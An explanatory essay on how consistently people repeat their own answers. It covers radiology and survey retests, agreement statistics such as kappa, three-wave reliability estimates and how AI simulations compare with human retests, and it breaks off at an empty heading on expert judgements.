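# How consistently people answer the same question twice, and when pooling their answers gives a reliable result

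## Why one person gives two answers to the same question

Self-agreement, also called test-retest or intra-rater agreement, is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It is rarely perfect. Doctors reading scans and citizens answering opinion polls reverse some of their earlier answers, even when nothing relevant has changed. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a group answer, which combines many judgements by averaging, voting or another rule, because each judgement might have been different on another day.

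*Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994) describes a radiologist who, during a reading study, marked a woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as normal. Some months later, the researchers showed the same film at a meeting of the participants. The radiologist immediately saw what looked like an abnormality and was "fairly shocked" to have missed it. The woman's follow-up showed no cancer, so the second impression was not clearly better than the first.

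The meeting was a poor test, because the researchers had chosen the film for the disagreement it caused and everyone in the room had reason to look hard. In the study's stricter test, the radiologists reread the films after five months, and nobody told them that these were repeats. The typical radiologist still reversed their own biopsy recommendation for about 9% of the films.

Other reversals are harder to interpret. Godden and colleagues described to the British Society of Breast Radiology (2018) 85 instances in which a reader looked again at a screening film they had originally passed as clear. In 53 of them, the reader now wanted to call the woman back. But these were reviews of women who had since developed cancer, so the readers had relevant information they had lacked the first time. Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers from one occasion to the next when nothing relevant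 to the question has changed. The 53 reversals therefore reflect both occasion noise and hindsight, in unknown proportions.

### Answering from a sample of considerations

When Howard's radiologists discussed their disagreements, they identified three main sources. Some readers had not seen a feature that others saw. Some saw the same specks of calcium and agreed on what harmless specks look like, but disagreed on whether these specks fit that description. Others agreed on everything visible but differed in how much it took to worry them. Howard was explaining differences between readers, but there is no reason to expect one reader's attention, descriptions and threshold for worry to stay constant either. The shocked radiologist is a clear example of a lapse in attention.

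The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered a more general account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, to explain why only about half of Americans gave the same answer to a policy question six months apart. They proposed that most people have considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, rather than finished opinions. On most issues these considerations conflict. A person answers a question by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but those the person has thought about recently are more likely to.

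One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. On this account, the teacher need not have changed their mind, because they probably held both thoughts in both months and a different one came to mind each time.

Zaller and Feldman imagine a person for whom 80% of the considerations favour the liberal answer. If she answers from the single consideration that comes to mind, she gives the liberal answer 80% of the time, and two separate answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If she instead draws three considerations independently and goes with the majority, she gives the liberal answer with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and two answers match with probability 0.896² + 0.104², or about 0.81.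 Her answers are steadier because she consults more considerations, even though the mix she draws from is the same. This fits earlier work, cited by Zaller and Feldman, which found that people who know more about politics give steadier answers.

A 1987 survey put the same three policy questions to people twice, a month apart, and recorded what they said they were thinking about. Among people whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly split between the two sides, 50% to 63% gave the same answer both times, depending on the question and on how the interviewer drew out the remarks. Among people whose remarks all pointed one way, the range was 73% to 96%. The evenly split groups had only 7 to 16 people each. The comparison is also partly circular, because half the sample explained their answers just after giving them, and a person who switched sides and defended each answer would look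 conflicted for that reason alone. The other half gave their thoughts before answering, and among them the pattern was weaker but still present, so circularity probably doesn't fully explain it.

Zaller and Feldman also found that conflict among a person's remarks in a single interview was almost no help in predicting whether that person would change their answer. The teacher showed no hesitation in either May or June. A person who sounds settled today may still answer differently next month, and may not expect to.

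People recall recent thoughts more easily, so earlier questions can also affect their answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. That question made people think about fairness, and 73% then supported admitting communist reporters.

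Mood and setting may have a similar effect. Across 682 real decisions, college admissions officers gave academic strengths more weight on cloudy days and other strengths more weight on sunny ones. The applicants differed from day to day, so this is only indirect evidence that an officer would reverse a decision about the same applicant. The time between answers also matters. *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a study of breast lump images, reports that agreement between repeated readings was 0.77 at one month and 0.56 at three, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Readers' habits may drift over time, or readers may still partly remember the images after a month, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

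Zaller and Feldman developed their theory to explain political opinions. It plausibly extends by analogy to estimates of fact, though their survey did not test this. Someone guessing the weight of a suitcase may think of their own heavy suitcase on Monday and of a bag of shopping on Friday, and so give two different guesses.

### The three parts of an error

Whatever the psychology, the resulting errors have a simple structure. Suppose person i answers a question on occasion j, and let x_ij be the error, that is, the answer minus the truth. Then

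x_ij = μ + u_i + v_ij

The shared bias, μ, is the difference between the average answer of the population of judges and the truth. The personal bias, u_i, is the difference between person i's average answer and the population's average. The remainder, v_ij, is occasion noise. By definition, personal biases average to zero over the population, and each person's occasion noise averages to zero over all the occasions on which they might answer.

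Suppose three people each guess the weight of a 20 kg suitcase twice, some weeks apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that these three are the whole population and that the average of each person's two guesses equals their long-run average.

| Person and occasion | Guess (kg) | Error x | Shared bias μ | Personal bias u | Occasion noise v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first | 26 | +6 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
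| Ana, second | 24 | +4 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Ben, first | 20 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben, second | 24 | +4 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Cara, first | 20 | 0 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Cara, second | 18 | −2 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

The six guesses average 22 kg, which is 2 kg above the true weight, so the shared bias is +2 kg. Ana's own average is 25 kg, 3 kg above the overall average, and Cara's is 19 kg, 3 kg below it. The remaining error in each guess is occasion noise. Ben and Cara both guessed the exact weight on their first attempt because the errors in each guess happened to cancel, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that someone is a good judge.

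Outside a worked example nobody knows the true weight, and two guesses give only a rough idea of a person's average. Subtraction still gets some of the way. Take one person's two answers and subtract:

x_i1 − x_i2 = v_i1 − v_i2

The shared bias and the personal bias both drop out, which is why asking the same person again isolates occasion noise. Ben's guesses differ by 4 kg and all of that is noise. Now subtract the answers that two different people, i and k, give on the same occasion:

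x_ij − x_kj = (u_i − u_k) + (v_ij − v_kj)

This difference contains both personal bias and occasion noise, but the shared bias μ cancels out again. μ can't be measured by comparing answers only with each other, however many people give them.

The same influence can shift everyone's answers together or add noise, depending on who is exposed to it. If every respondent hears the question about American reporters first, the average answer shifts, and respondents may agree with one another more. Averaging doesn't remove this shared shift. If the order varies at random from one interview to the next, its effect becomes occasion noise, which averaging reduces.

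The model doesn't separate a rater's general severity from their reaction to one particular question. For example, Ana may overrate suitcases but judge sacks of flour well. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, uses separate terms for these two effects. With only one question, we can't tell them apart, so here u_i covers both.

### Reliability and validity

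Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well they capture what they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is perfectly reliable, but a person who weighs 70 kg will see 72 every morning. Stepping on it again will never reveal the error, which can be found only by testing the scale with a known weight. For human judgement, the equivalent of the known weight is a set of questions whose answers have been established by other means.

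A scale can also give inconsistent readings, varying between 67 and 73 for a true weight of 70. Any one reading is a poor guide, but the average of many would be close to 70. The Stanford AIMS Lab's position is therefore too strong if taken literally. It treats reliability as a precondition of validity, and holds that a procedure giving different results every time cannot be measuring anything about its object. Collecting more readings helps with this kind of unreliability, but the steady two-kilogram error calls for a different scale.

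Self-agreement and agreement between judges are both ways of checking reliability, and people often confuse them. Agreement between judges (inter-rater agreement) is how often different people give the same answer to the same question. Personal bias and occasion noise both lower it, as the two subtractions show, so we would expect it to be lower than self-agreement. In Howard's study, two different radiologists typically agreed on biopsy for 85% of films, compared with 91% for one radiologist's two readings of the same films.

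Many large datasets show only how often different judges agree. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 401,682 women in the English breast screening programme, where two readers judge each mammogram independently. Two readers may disagree because their standards consistently differ, or because one of them judged less well than usual that day. When each reader judges a mammogram only once, researchers cannot tell which explanation is right, however many women the study includes. Training readers to a common standard might remove consistent differences, but it would do little about day-to-day lapses.

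All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer, as it does when people estimate a suitcase's weight or judge whether a woman has cancer. There may be no correct answer to whether the government should spend more, or which of two poems is better. In that case μ has no meaning, and u_i is a difference of opinion that a fair survey should preserve, rather than an error. Occasion noise still has a meaning, because one can still ask whether a person would give the same answer next month. Many practical questions involve both fact and opinion. Whether a shadow on a film is a tumour is a matter of fact, but how much suspicion justifies a biopsy depends partly on how one weighs a missed cancer against a needless operation.

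A group answer can therefore be checked for whether it is repeatable and, where there is a true answer, whether it is right. It is repeatable if it would come out the same with the same people on another day, or with different people from the same population. That depends on occasion noise and, if the people change, on personal bias too. Asking the question repeatedly can show whether an answer is repeatable, even if nobody knows the true answer. The three people with the suitcase gave an answer that was repeatable but wrong, since they averaged exactly 22 kg on both occasions and the suitcase weighed 20 kg.

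## How to measure a person's agreement with themselves

Most of the difficulty in measuring self-agreement is in designing the retest, where people answer the same questions again, because small design choices can make people look much more or less consistent than they are.

### Running a retest

The researcher first chooses the items, which are the questions, images or texts that people will judge. The set should cover a range of difficulty, because almost everyone repeats almost every answer on easy items, while even a careful judge looks inconsistent on borderline ones. A random sample of the real workload gives a realistic mix. Researchers can add extra hard items, but should then report results for the hard and easy ones separately. Using more items makes the estimate more precise. If a person's true rate of repeating their answers is 85%, a retest on 200 items will usually give a result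 within 5 percentage points of that, and a retest on 50 items within 10.

In the second round, people must not see their earlier answers, and ideally they do not know which items are repeats. Mixing the repeats with new items helps to hide them. Some repeats will still look familiar, but this is less of a problem than remembering the earlier answers, because only a remembered answer can make the second answer depend on the first. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, a study of how much people's ratings of images vary, draws this distinction between recognising an image and recalling the rating one gave it.

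Items should appear in a new random order each time. Earlier questions can change later answers, as in the experiment on communist reporters, so a fixed order could push a person the same way in both rounds and inflate their agreement. When people compare two options side by side, the researcher should also shuffle the sides. Someone who always picks the option on the left scores 100% if the sides stay the same and 0% if they are swapped. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends swapping to expose this habit in language models that act as judges, and it also works on people. Swapping a random half of the repeated pairs is best. If people repeat 90% of their choices on the unswapped pairs and only 75% on the swapped ones, position is influencing them.

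The instructions, the answer scale and the material should stay the same both times. Simply Psychology's *Reliability In Psychology* describes a 2015 comparison of two ways to check psychiatric diagnoses. When a second clinician worked from an audio recording of the first interview, average agreement was 0.80 on the kappa scale (explained below). When the second clinician did a new interview, it was 0.47, although patients reported much the same symptoms both times. The new interview probably brought out different information. Similarly, when a doctor re-examines a patient instead of rereading the same scan, the result combines the doctor's own inconsistency with differences in what there was to see.

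### How long to wait

When people are asked the same question again too soon, they remember their first answer and repeat it, which inflates agreement. Waiting too long lowers agreement because some people will have changed their minds.

*Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) reviews how often people reproduce an earlier answer. In one study, about 70% did so after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya also asked 3,809 members of a German survey panel to repeat an answer they had given on a scale from 0 to 10 four months earlier, or to guess it if they couldn't remember. People picked exactly the same point in 29% of cases.

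Not all of these matches come from memory. People said they remembered their earlier answer in 31% of cases, and they repeated it correctly in 34% of those. When they said they did not remember, they still repeated it correctly 27% of the time, through luck or because their opinion had not changed. The 7-point difference is an estimate of the effect of memory, and since it applies to only 31% of cases, memory accounts for about 2% of all answers. Even that may be too high, because people claimed to remember extreme answers more often, and someone with a strong opinion may give the same answer again without remembering it.

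Four months is therefore long enough, and a few weeks may also be enough. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an experiment with a gap of 17 to 25 days, in which encouraging people to repeat their earlier responses, or discouraging them, made almost no difference to reliability. Dohmen and Jagelka (2023), in *Accounting For Individual-Specific Reliability of Self-Assessed Measures of Economic Preferences*, retested 651 young adults on their personality, preferences and well-being after gaps of 2 to 11 weeks. The correlation between the two sets of answers did not depend on the gap. Fading memory and real change would both have lowered the correlation as the gap grew, so neither seems to have mattered much over that period.

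A gap of three to ten weeks is a reasonable default for questions like these, but it won't suit every task. In the breast ultrasound study, agreement fell sharply between one month and three months. A researcher who is unsure can retest a random half of the items early and the other half late. If agreement is the same in both halves, the interval probably isn't distorting the result.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

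The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items that get the same answer both times. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two moderators each label 200 messages as safe or unsafe, then label the same messages again a month later. One moderator has an even mix of safe and unsafe messages, while nine in ten of the other's look safe.

| | Even mix | Nine in ten safe |
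|---|---|---|
| Safe both times | 85 | 165 |
| Unsafe both times | 85 | 5 |
| Safe, then unsafe | 15 | 15 |
| Unsafe, then safe | 15 | 15 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that a person would reach by giving the same proportions of answers without looking at the messages:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

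Someone who answers at random, saying "safe" nine times in ten, will match their own earlier answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The second moderator's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The first moderator's answers are evenly mixed, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. On a widely used set of labels, which Simply Psychology reproduces, the first moderator's agreement is "substantial" and the second's is "slight".

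Both statistics are correct, but they measure different things. Both moderators changed 15% of their labels on a second look. The second moderator does badly at finding unsafe messages, though. They first called 20 messages unsafe, but called only 5 of those unsafe again. Kappa reflects this inconsistency, which percentage agreement hides. But kappa also depends on the mix of items, so the same person can seem more or less consistent when kappas are compared across sets with different mixes.

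When one answer is rare, kappa is also imprecise, because it depends on only a few items. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions for language models, three people each gave every Danish question one of two labels. All three agreed on 84% of questions, but kappa was 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero.

Some researchers switch to an adjusted statistic. *Novel approaches to measuring knowledge among frontline health workers in India* uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two possible answers is twice the percentage agreement minus 1. This is percentage agreement on another scale, so it hides the same weakness, and both moderators score 0.70. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement statistics, recommends reporting confidence intervals and analysing the pattern of disagreements. For a question with two answers,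 the easiest way to show the pattern is to publish the four counts.

Exact agreement is too strict a measure for a rating scale, because a change from 7 to 8 counts the same as a change from 7 to 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for inexact matches. In the version that Rettig and Struminskaya used, an answer one point away on an 11-point scale earns 90% of the credit for a match. Their panel members gave exactly the same answer only 29% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.41 because many of the misses were small.

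### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

For numerical answers, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Shifting every answer in one set by the same amount doesn't change it. If a teacher gives three essays 2, 4 and 6 in March, and 4, 6 and 8 in April, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every essay's mark changed.

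The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the answers that comes from lasting differences between the items. It has several versions, so a report should name the one it used. One version ignores uniform shifts and would also give the teacher a 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts the shift as error and gives 0.67. *Validity and Reliability of the Danish Version of the Adult Eating Behavior Questionnaire* specified absolute agreement in its plan for a 14-day retest. With 200 people and a coefficient of 0.75, the expected margin of error was 0.06 to 0.08.

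Both correlations depend on how much the items differ from one another. Suppose a person's occasion noise has a variance of 1. If the items' lasting differences have a variance of 9, the intraclass correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. If the items are more similar and their lasting differences have a variance of 1, the correlation is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50, even though the person is just as consistent. For numerical answers, it therefore helps to report the noise in its original units as well. The difference between a person's two answers includes the noise from both, so dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √2 gives the standard deviation of the noise. If the differences between guesses of luggage weight have a standard deviation of 2.8 kg, a typical guess varies by about 2 kg from one day to another.

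Survey researchers usually calculate correlations across people, one question at a time. Personal bias then counts as a lasting difference between people and raises the coefficient. A high value means one answer is a good guide to how a person compares with others.

### From self-agreement to choice probability

Percentage agreement has a simple link to how strongly a person leans towards one answer. Suppose a person picks A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and that the two occasions are independent. They pick A twice with probability q² and B twice with probability (1 − q)², so they repeat themselves with probability

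s = q² + (1 − q)²

This is the general form of the calculation for Zaller and Feldman's imaginary respondent. Solving for q gives the probability of the answer that the person usually gives:

q = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

With s = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and q is 0.8.

| Probability of the usual answer, q | Self-agreement, s |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 52% |
| 0.70 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 82% |
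| 0.95 | 90.5% |

On a two-way question, people who choose by tossing a coin still repeat themselves half the time, so self-agreement of 52% is close to chance. The same calculation applies to two observers who make independent errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares the mistakes of people and vision models, notes that two such observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items.

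In practice q varies from item to item, so converting average self-agreement into an average q gives only an approximation. Suppose a person is certain about half the items and leans 60 to 40 on the rest. Their self-agreement is 100% on the first half and 52% on the second, which averages 76%. The formula converts 76% into a q of 0.86, but the true average is 0.80. The formula overstates the average q whenever q differs between items.

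The error is largest when the person is certain on some items and tosses a coin on the rest. If 36% of items are certain and 64% are coin tosses, self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the average probability of the usual answer, q, is also 0.68. An average self-agreement of 0.68 can therefore come from an average q anywhere from 0.68 to 0.80.

People also differ in how reliably they answer. Dohmen and Jagelka found that two types, one reliable and one unreliable, described their respondents reasonably well, so an average over everyone may not describe either type. Respondents who said that their answers described them very accurately answered with 40% less noise than the rest. With only two answers per item, a researcher can see whether they match but cannot estimate q for any single item, which would take many more repeats.

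### Why self-agreement is not a ceiling on prediction

It seems natural to assume that nobody can predict a person's answers better than that person can repeat them. Many researchers have assumed something similar about agreement between judges. For example, *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a classifier can match their labels.

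A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. If a person picks A over B with probability 0.8 each time, two of their answers will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). An ideal predictor that knows this probability always predicts A, and matches any single answer 80% of the time. Occasion noise affects both of the person's answers but not the prediction, so the prediction matches more often.

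The ideal predictor is at least as accurate as the person's own retest. If q is the probability of the person's usual answer, the retest matches the first answer with probability q² + (1 − q)². This cannot exceed q² + q(1 − q), which equals q, the ideal predictor's accuracy. Self-agreement is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling for predicting single answers. When average self-agreement is 68%, that ceiling is between 68% and 80%, depending on how q varies.

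The same holds for numerical answers. Simply Psychology explains that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a person's answers have a reliability of 0.64, two sets of them will correlate at 0.64, but a noiseless predictor could correlate with either set at up to √(1 × 0.64) = 0.80.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who applied the same rule with random variation, and trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, averaged over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. Because the two annotators were identical, the result applies equally to one annotator who labels everything twice. The paper also cites an earlier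 review that found 20 real systems whose performance exceeded the agreement between annotators.

They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them less noisy, and letting them use information that the model lacked. The model still beat the annotators' agreement under a wide range of conditions, but fell short when the missing information mattered enough. The supposed ceiling has probably seemed real because older systems missed much of what people noticed, and so rarely reached it. Agreement was still a useful guide to how well a model would do, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two in the first simulation.

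A predictor can therefore match a person's answers better than the person matches their own, which matters when researchers use a survey retest as the benchmark for an AI simulation of the respondents. Poor information separately limits prediction. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a study of clinical prediction, the noise is in the model's input measurements. Repeating those measurements raises the best achievable accuracy, but by less each time.

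### Separating error from real change

Two rounds of answers cannot show whether a person who switched was inconsistent or had changed their mind. Three rounds, which survey researchers call waves, can separate the two under certain assumptions. Occasion noise weakens the correlation between any two waves by the same amount, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between the first and third waves more than the correlation between consecutive waves.

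Let R be the reliability of the answers, here the share of their variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Let c12 be the correlation between people's underlying positions in waves 1 and 2, and c23 the same for waves 2 and 3. These are the correlations that would appear if answers contained no noise. The observed correlations are then

r12 = R × c12

r23 = R × c23

r13 = R × c12 × c23

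Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels out the real change:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied this method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, which interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. One question asked whether they had a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any in the people running banks and financial institutions. Scoring these answers 3, 2 and 1 and using the published counts gives r12 = 0.37, r23 = 0.39 and r13 = 0.27. The reliability is

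R = 0.37 × 0.39 / 0.27 = 0.53

Dividing each two-year correlation by 0.53 gives the stability of people's underlying positions, which is about 0.70 for 2006 to 2008 and 0.74 for 2008 to 2010. Without real change, the correlation between the first two waves would have been about 0.53 instead of 0.37. Someone with only those two waves might have blamed all of the inconsistency on noise. Hout and Hastings also found an average stability of 0.72, although they used a type of correlation designed for questions with few possible answers, which tends to give higher values.

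Stability here refers only to people's positions relative to one another, so a fall in confidence that affected everyone equally would leave all three correlations unchanged. Confidence in banks did fall as the financial crisis unfolded, with the share of people who had hardly any rising from 15% in 2006 to 42% in 2010.

The method rests on three assumptions. The first is that errors in different waves are unrelated, which fails if people remember and repeat their earlier answers. The two-year gaps make that unlikely. The second is that reliability stays constant. If it doesn't, the formula gives the reliability of the middle wave. The third is that a person's position in wave 1 affects their position in wave 3 only through their position in wave 2.

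Hout and Hastings could partly check the model with facts that never change, such as month of birth. These should have a stability of 1, and the estimates were close to that. Other questions violated the model's assumptions. People's answers about their confidence in the executive branch of the government were almost uncorrelated between 2006 and 2010, because an election in between had replaced the people running it. Dividing by this near-zero correlation produced a reliability of 10.0, although reliability should not exceed 1.

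Even when the assumptions hold, sampling error can change the estimate considerably. In the banking example, a correlation of 0.27 from 821 people could easily be off by 0.03, which would move the reliability from 0.53 to 0.48 or 0.60. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that this sampling error can be very large, especially when people's positions change a lot, and that small departures from step-by-step change can cause a large bias. More waves help but don't remove these problems. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, used five waves at a time, and 49 of their 291 models still failed at first or gave impossible negative variances.

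An estimate of reliability that is too low is harder to spot than an impossible one such as 10.0, because it can look plausible. Suppose some people lose their jobs in a recession and later return to work. Their answers in waves 1 and 3 will match better than step-by-step change allows, which raises r13 and lowers the estimated reliability. Hout and Hastings suspect that this happened with their questions about employment. If so, the formula treated some real job losses and returns to work as errors in people's answers.

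## How often people change their answers

When researchers repeat a question after a week or more, people usually give the same answer 50% to 90% of the time. These are the shares of matching answers in the main retests:

| Task | Who answered | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey questions | 1,052 US adults | 2 weeks | 79.5% |
| Personality items, five-point scale | 200 of the same adults | 2 weeks | 58% |
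| Economic games for real money | 200 of the same adults | 2 weeks | 53% |
| Moral dilemmas, seven-point scale | 288 adults, mostly British | 6 to 8 days | 51% |
| Which of two patients should get a kidney, contested pairs | 52 online participants | Up to 2 weeks | About 80% |
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 102 radiologists | 3 to 9 months | 79% |
| Whether a spine X-ray shows a serious problem | 13 radiologists and chiropractors | 3 months | 87% |
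| Whether two fingerprints match | 72 examiners | 7 months | About 90% |

Experts have some of the highest figures, but this doesn't show that they are more consistent than the public. Answering at random would have produced about 50% agreement for the radiologists, who chose between two answers, but only 20% on the personality items, which had five. The mix of easy and borderline cases also differed. For planning, the most useful row is the one whose answer scale and mix of cases are closest to those of the planned task.

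### Survey answers, personality and games

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, measured how well people reproduce their own answers, for comparison with how well AI simulations predict them. In the version of November 2026, 1,052 US adults repeated 79.5% of their answers to 150 General Social Survey questions after two weeks. Random guessing would have matched 35% of the answers. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3%, about 20 percentage points less than people's own retest.

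The best simulation that wasn't trained on other participants' answers matched 72.8% of participants' answers. It used a two-hour interview with each person and their other survey answers. When the researchers ran it twice for 200 of the participants, it repeated 95% of its answers. It was much more consistent than the people it imitated, but it still got more than a quarter of their answers wrong.

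Some features of the retest probably raised the 79.5%. The survey included questions about people's background and work, where answers should rarely change in two weeks. The questions also came in the same order both times, so any order effects would have been similar. Only 72% of the people who finished the first round completed the second, and they may have been the more careful ones. The interview may have lowered the figure, because it came before the first survey but not the second and could have brought considerations to mind that were less prominent two weeks later.

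Self-agreement did not differ greatly between groups. The gap was 5.2 points between the most and least consistent political groups and 1.4 points between women and men. Self-agreement also varied by question. Across 131 questions that also appeared in Hout and Hastings's analysis of the General Social Survey, those with lower reliability over several years tended to have lower self-agreement over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.68. Researchers can therefore use old panel data to predict which questions will get unstable answers.

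How consistent people appear on personality questions depends heavily on the statistic used. The subset of 200 people gave the same answer in both rounds to 58% of the 44 personality items, but their scores on the five personality traits, such as extraversion, correlated at 0.88 between the rounds.

A trait score averages about nine items, so small changes in different directions partly cancel. Suppose the occasion noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and is independent from item to item. In an average of nine items, it falls to 0.6 / √9 = 0.2. If people's lasting positions also have a standard deviation of 0.6, the retest correlation for one item is

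0.6² / (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.50

and for the average of nine items it is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.90

The people are equally inconsistent in both calculations. Readers can rely on the higher figure when they need a trait score, but not when they need the answer to a single item.

Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 for personality. They calculated it within each person, comparing the pattern of the person's five trait scores in the first round with that in the second. The figure is high partly because different people's profiles tend to have a similar shape. Simulations given only five demographic facts about a person reached 0.73 on the same measure, although their errors were as large as those from guessing the sample average for everyone.

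The gap between measures is even wider for the economic games. In one, participants decided how much of $5 to give a stranger. In another, they chose whether to cooperate with someone or take advantage of them.

| Measure | Personality | Economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same answer | 58% | 53% |
| Correlation across people | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Correlation within each person's profile | 0.95 | 0.90 |

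The first two rows come from the subset of 200 people, and the last comes from the whole sample. The 0.90 mostly reflects that nearly everyone gives more in some games than in others. For a researcher who wants to know which people are more generous, the 0.44 is the better figure to plan with.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger retest with 2,058 US adults. Participants repeated 16 experiments on judgement and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product, about two to four weeks after first answering. The average "test-retest accuracy" was 81.7%.

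Toubia and colleagues describe this as in line with earlier results, including those of Park and colleagues. But on questions with more than two possible answers, they gave partial credit for close answers. A person who moves from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, a third of its length, scores 67%. Someone who answered at random both times on that scale would score about 62% on average. In the economic games, for example, only about half of participants' choices were exactly the same both times, but the average difference between the two choices was 21% of the scale, which would count as 79% accuracy under this scoring.

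### Moral judgements

Many people expect moral judgements to be more stable than tastes. Someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and defends it on Tuesday seems to owe an explanation, unlike someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next.

Researchers gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. Participants rated whether someone should carry out the act, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repeats less obvious. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 for individual dilemmas.

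About 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. Only 14% switched sides, from saying the act should happen to saying it should not, or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, and the remaining 24% became stronger or weaker without changing sides. Researchers sometimes use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, meaning that they judge acts by their overall consequences, but about one person in seven would fall on the other side a week later.

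Another group of researchers asked for yes-or-no judgements on five dilemmas, repeated the questions after at least eight days, and also found a correlation of 0.66. But they calculated it from each person's average over the five dilemmas, which removes some noise, so answers to single dilemmas were probably less stable than that figure suggests.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions on the screen and the order of the facts about them to make the repeats harder to recognise.

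Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three to be contested. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and the second 20, but the first had been waiting longer and had an elderly relative to support. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

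In the second of the two experiments, 52 participants gave enough answers to analyse, and they saw each repeated pair twice per session. Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the first experiment, with 19 people, stability was 90% to 95% on the pairs meant to be contested, but only one of those pairs divided people as much as the researchers intended.

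These percentages measure stability, which Boerstler and colleagues defined as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient the person chose more often. They are not rates of self-agreement. Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 sessions would score 80%, and nobody can score below 50%. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often.

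The chance that two of a person's answers match is lower than their stability. For someone with a stability of 86%, the formula given earlier puts it at 76%. Participants' stability on the contested pairs ranged from close to 50%, which is nearly random, to 100%. Given this spread, about 80% of repeated answers would match on average.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients, not just the six repeated pairs. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Perhaps half of the disagreement between models of the same person came from fitting them to so few answers, because models fitted to an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule agreed on only 89% of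 pairs. The rest seems to come from people changing how they made decisions between sessions.

### Expert judgements

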